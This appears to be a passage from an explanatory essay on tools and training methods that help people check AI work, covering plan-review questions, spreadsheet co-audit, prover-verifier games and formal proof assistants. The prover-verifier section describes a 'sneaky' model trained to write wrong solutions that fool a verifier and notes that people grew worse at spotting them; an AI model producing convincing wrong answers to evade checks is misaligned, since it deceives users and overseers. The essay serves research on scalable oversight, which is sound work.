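A newer experiment suggests that the choice of question matters. Many AI systems now show a plan before or alongside their work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, such as a report on a set of product reviews. One group had to answer questions about what the plan assumed before they could see the draft. A second group had to consider how the result would change if a key step were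 different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. For example, a plan to summarise product reviews might assume that they all describe the current model, and proofreading the draft would not reveal that. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better, or even worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that people performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that lets users vote on the design could easily discard the one that helps them catch more errors.

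### Showing the steps in a spreadsheet

Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) use the term *co-audit* for tools that help a person double-check AI-generated work. Their examples come from spreadsheets. One tool writes code for the calculation a user requests, then translates the code into numbered steps in plain English. The user can edit a step and see how the result changes. Another tool, ColDeco, splits a calculation into intermediate columns and groups the rows that the calculation handles in the same way.

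The treasurer's program could come with steps like these:

1. Add up the amounts in the "Donation" column.
2. Count the rows that contain a donation.
3. Divide the total by the count.

The treasurer can see from the second step, without reading any code, that the program counts donations instead of donors. A tool could also show the assumption behind that step, that every row is a different person. It could then provide a few empty rows where the treasurer can enter a test with a known answer, such as two gifts from Ann and one from Ben.

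None of this would reliably expose the version that skips amounts typed with a comma, because its steps sound right and a small test might not include a comma. Grouping the rows would expose it by showing 395 donations that the program added up and five that it ignored. The treasurer could see at once that all five contain commas. None of these checks, including grouping, would reveal the security flaw in the search box.

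The system has to write the steps from the code. If it wrote them from the treasurer's request, they would describe an average per donor even if the program calculated something else. A language model might still describe the code wrongly, and Gordon and colleagues warn against relying on a model to audit itself. A program that translates each command by fixed rules is safer, though its descriptions may be clumsier.

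Gordon and colleagues offer design principles and working prototypes but don't test whether co-audit makes people more accurate. They cite an experiment in which people using an AI search tool found wrong information faster when colour marked the tool's lower-confidence numbers. But the interface that helped people follow an AI agent's steps in spreadsheets barely improved their final results. Gordon and colleagues also expect some people to trust a checking tool too much, and others to ignore it if they have to verify too many things.

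### Training models to write solutions that people can follow

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually became unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

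Their alternative is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier versions of the prover.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

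The next verifier trains on the latest sneaky solutions, so old tricks stop working. Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover (*completeness*) and reject every wrong solution, however the sneaky prover writes it (*soundness*). That would mean an f of 0 and a d of 100%, which real models only approach. The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

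Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly, although the model's training used no human judgements. The final model's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more were correct. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky solutions, but this comes from a pilot test with design flaws.

Training for legibility reduced accuracy, a loss that the researchers call the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that Kirchner and colleagues' model was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be right. That is a large loss for users. If they catch half of the less legible model's errors and reject 10% of its correct answers, about 12% of the answers they accept will be wrong. If they also reject 10% of the more legible model's correct answers,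 they would have to catch about 81% of its errors to match that rate. They would also have only 54 correct answers to use out of every 100, instead of 72.

Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by splitting the job between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator then keeps that answer but rewrites the solution in a form that a weaker model can check. In a test on 1,024 problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A single model that Kim and Lee trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' was right only 22.3% of the time.

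The translator has to pass on the solver's answers even when they are wrong. During training, it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer look convincing, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could spot the errors in its solutions. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, which may not be enough to help people find errors. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers define legibility inconsistently, and a solution that reads coherently from line to line can still skip a critical step that only a strong model could fill in.

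A verifier that learned from examples can also fail on a trick that wasn't in those examples. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* contrasts such training games with "self-proving" models, which must prove each answer to a fixed checking procedure written by people. That procedure must reject false answers from any source. The model may fail to prove some correct answers, but a user would have much better grounds to trust the answers that pass.

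### Proofs that software can check

Mathematics has the strongest checks of this kind. In a *proof assistant*, people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Neither confident wording nor the author's identity affects the result. Unless the program has a bug, people can know that an accepted proof is valid without reading it.

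This makes it possible to check work on a scale that would exhaust human readers. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days and exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

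People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose the treasurer wants a program that lists donations from smallest to largest, and an AI proves that its program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement, so the statement should have required the list to contain exactly the original donations as well. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. If a theorem assumes a number that is both above 5 and below 3, any conclusion follows, even a false one, and the software will accept the proof.

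Reading the statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it can take rare expertise. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, November 2026) describes a computer-checked proof that OpenAI released in October 2026. The proof shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Software could verify that the steps were valid, but not that the formal definitions captured what physicists and mathematicians mean by such a theory.

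A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., November 2026), also says that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on. A correct proof can still have this fault, and proof assistants do not check for it.

Most everyday tasks have no such checker because nobody can state precisely what a correct result would be. The tenant wants a summary that includes everything important, and what is important depends on their plans and what they already know. Even where someone could write a formal statement, writing it might take longer than doing the task. Proof assistants take their starting assumptions as given, so they can't find out whether a flat is in Scotland or a donor really gave £1,200. Some questions have no answer yet. Fok and Weld point out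 that two people can submit identical loan applications and only one of them may later default, so no explanation based on the forms could verify a prediction for either.

Software can still check parts of an everyday output. It can add up a column again, confirm that a court case exists or compare a quotation with its source. If the lease summary quoted the notice clause next to its claim about notice, software could confirm that the wording was exact, and the tenant could see in a few seconds that only the landlord has the right to end the lease. The tenant would still have to look elsewhere for the duty to repaint, which the summary never mentioned.
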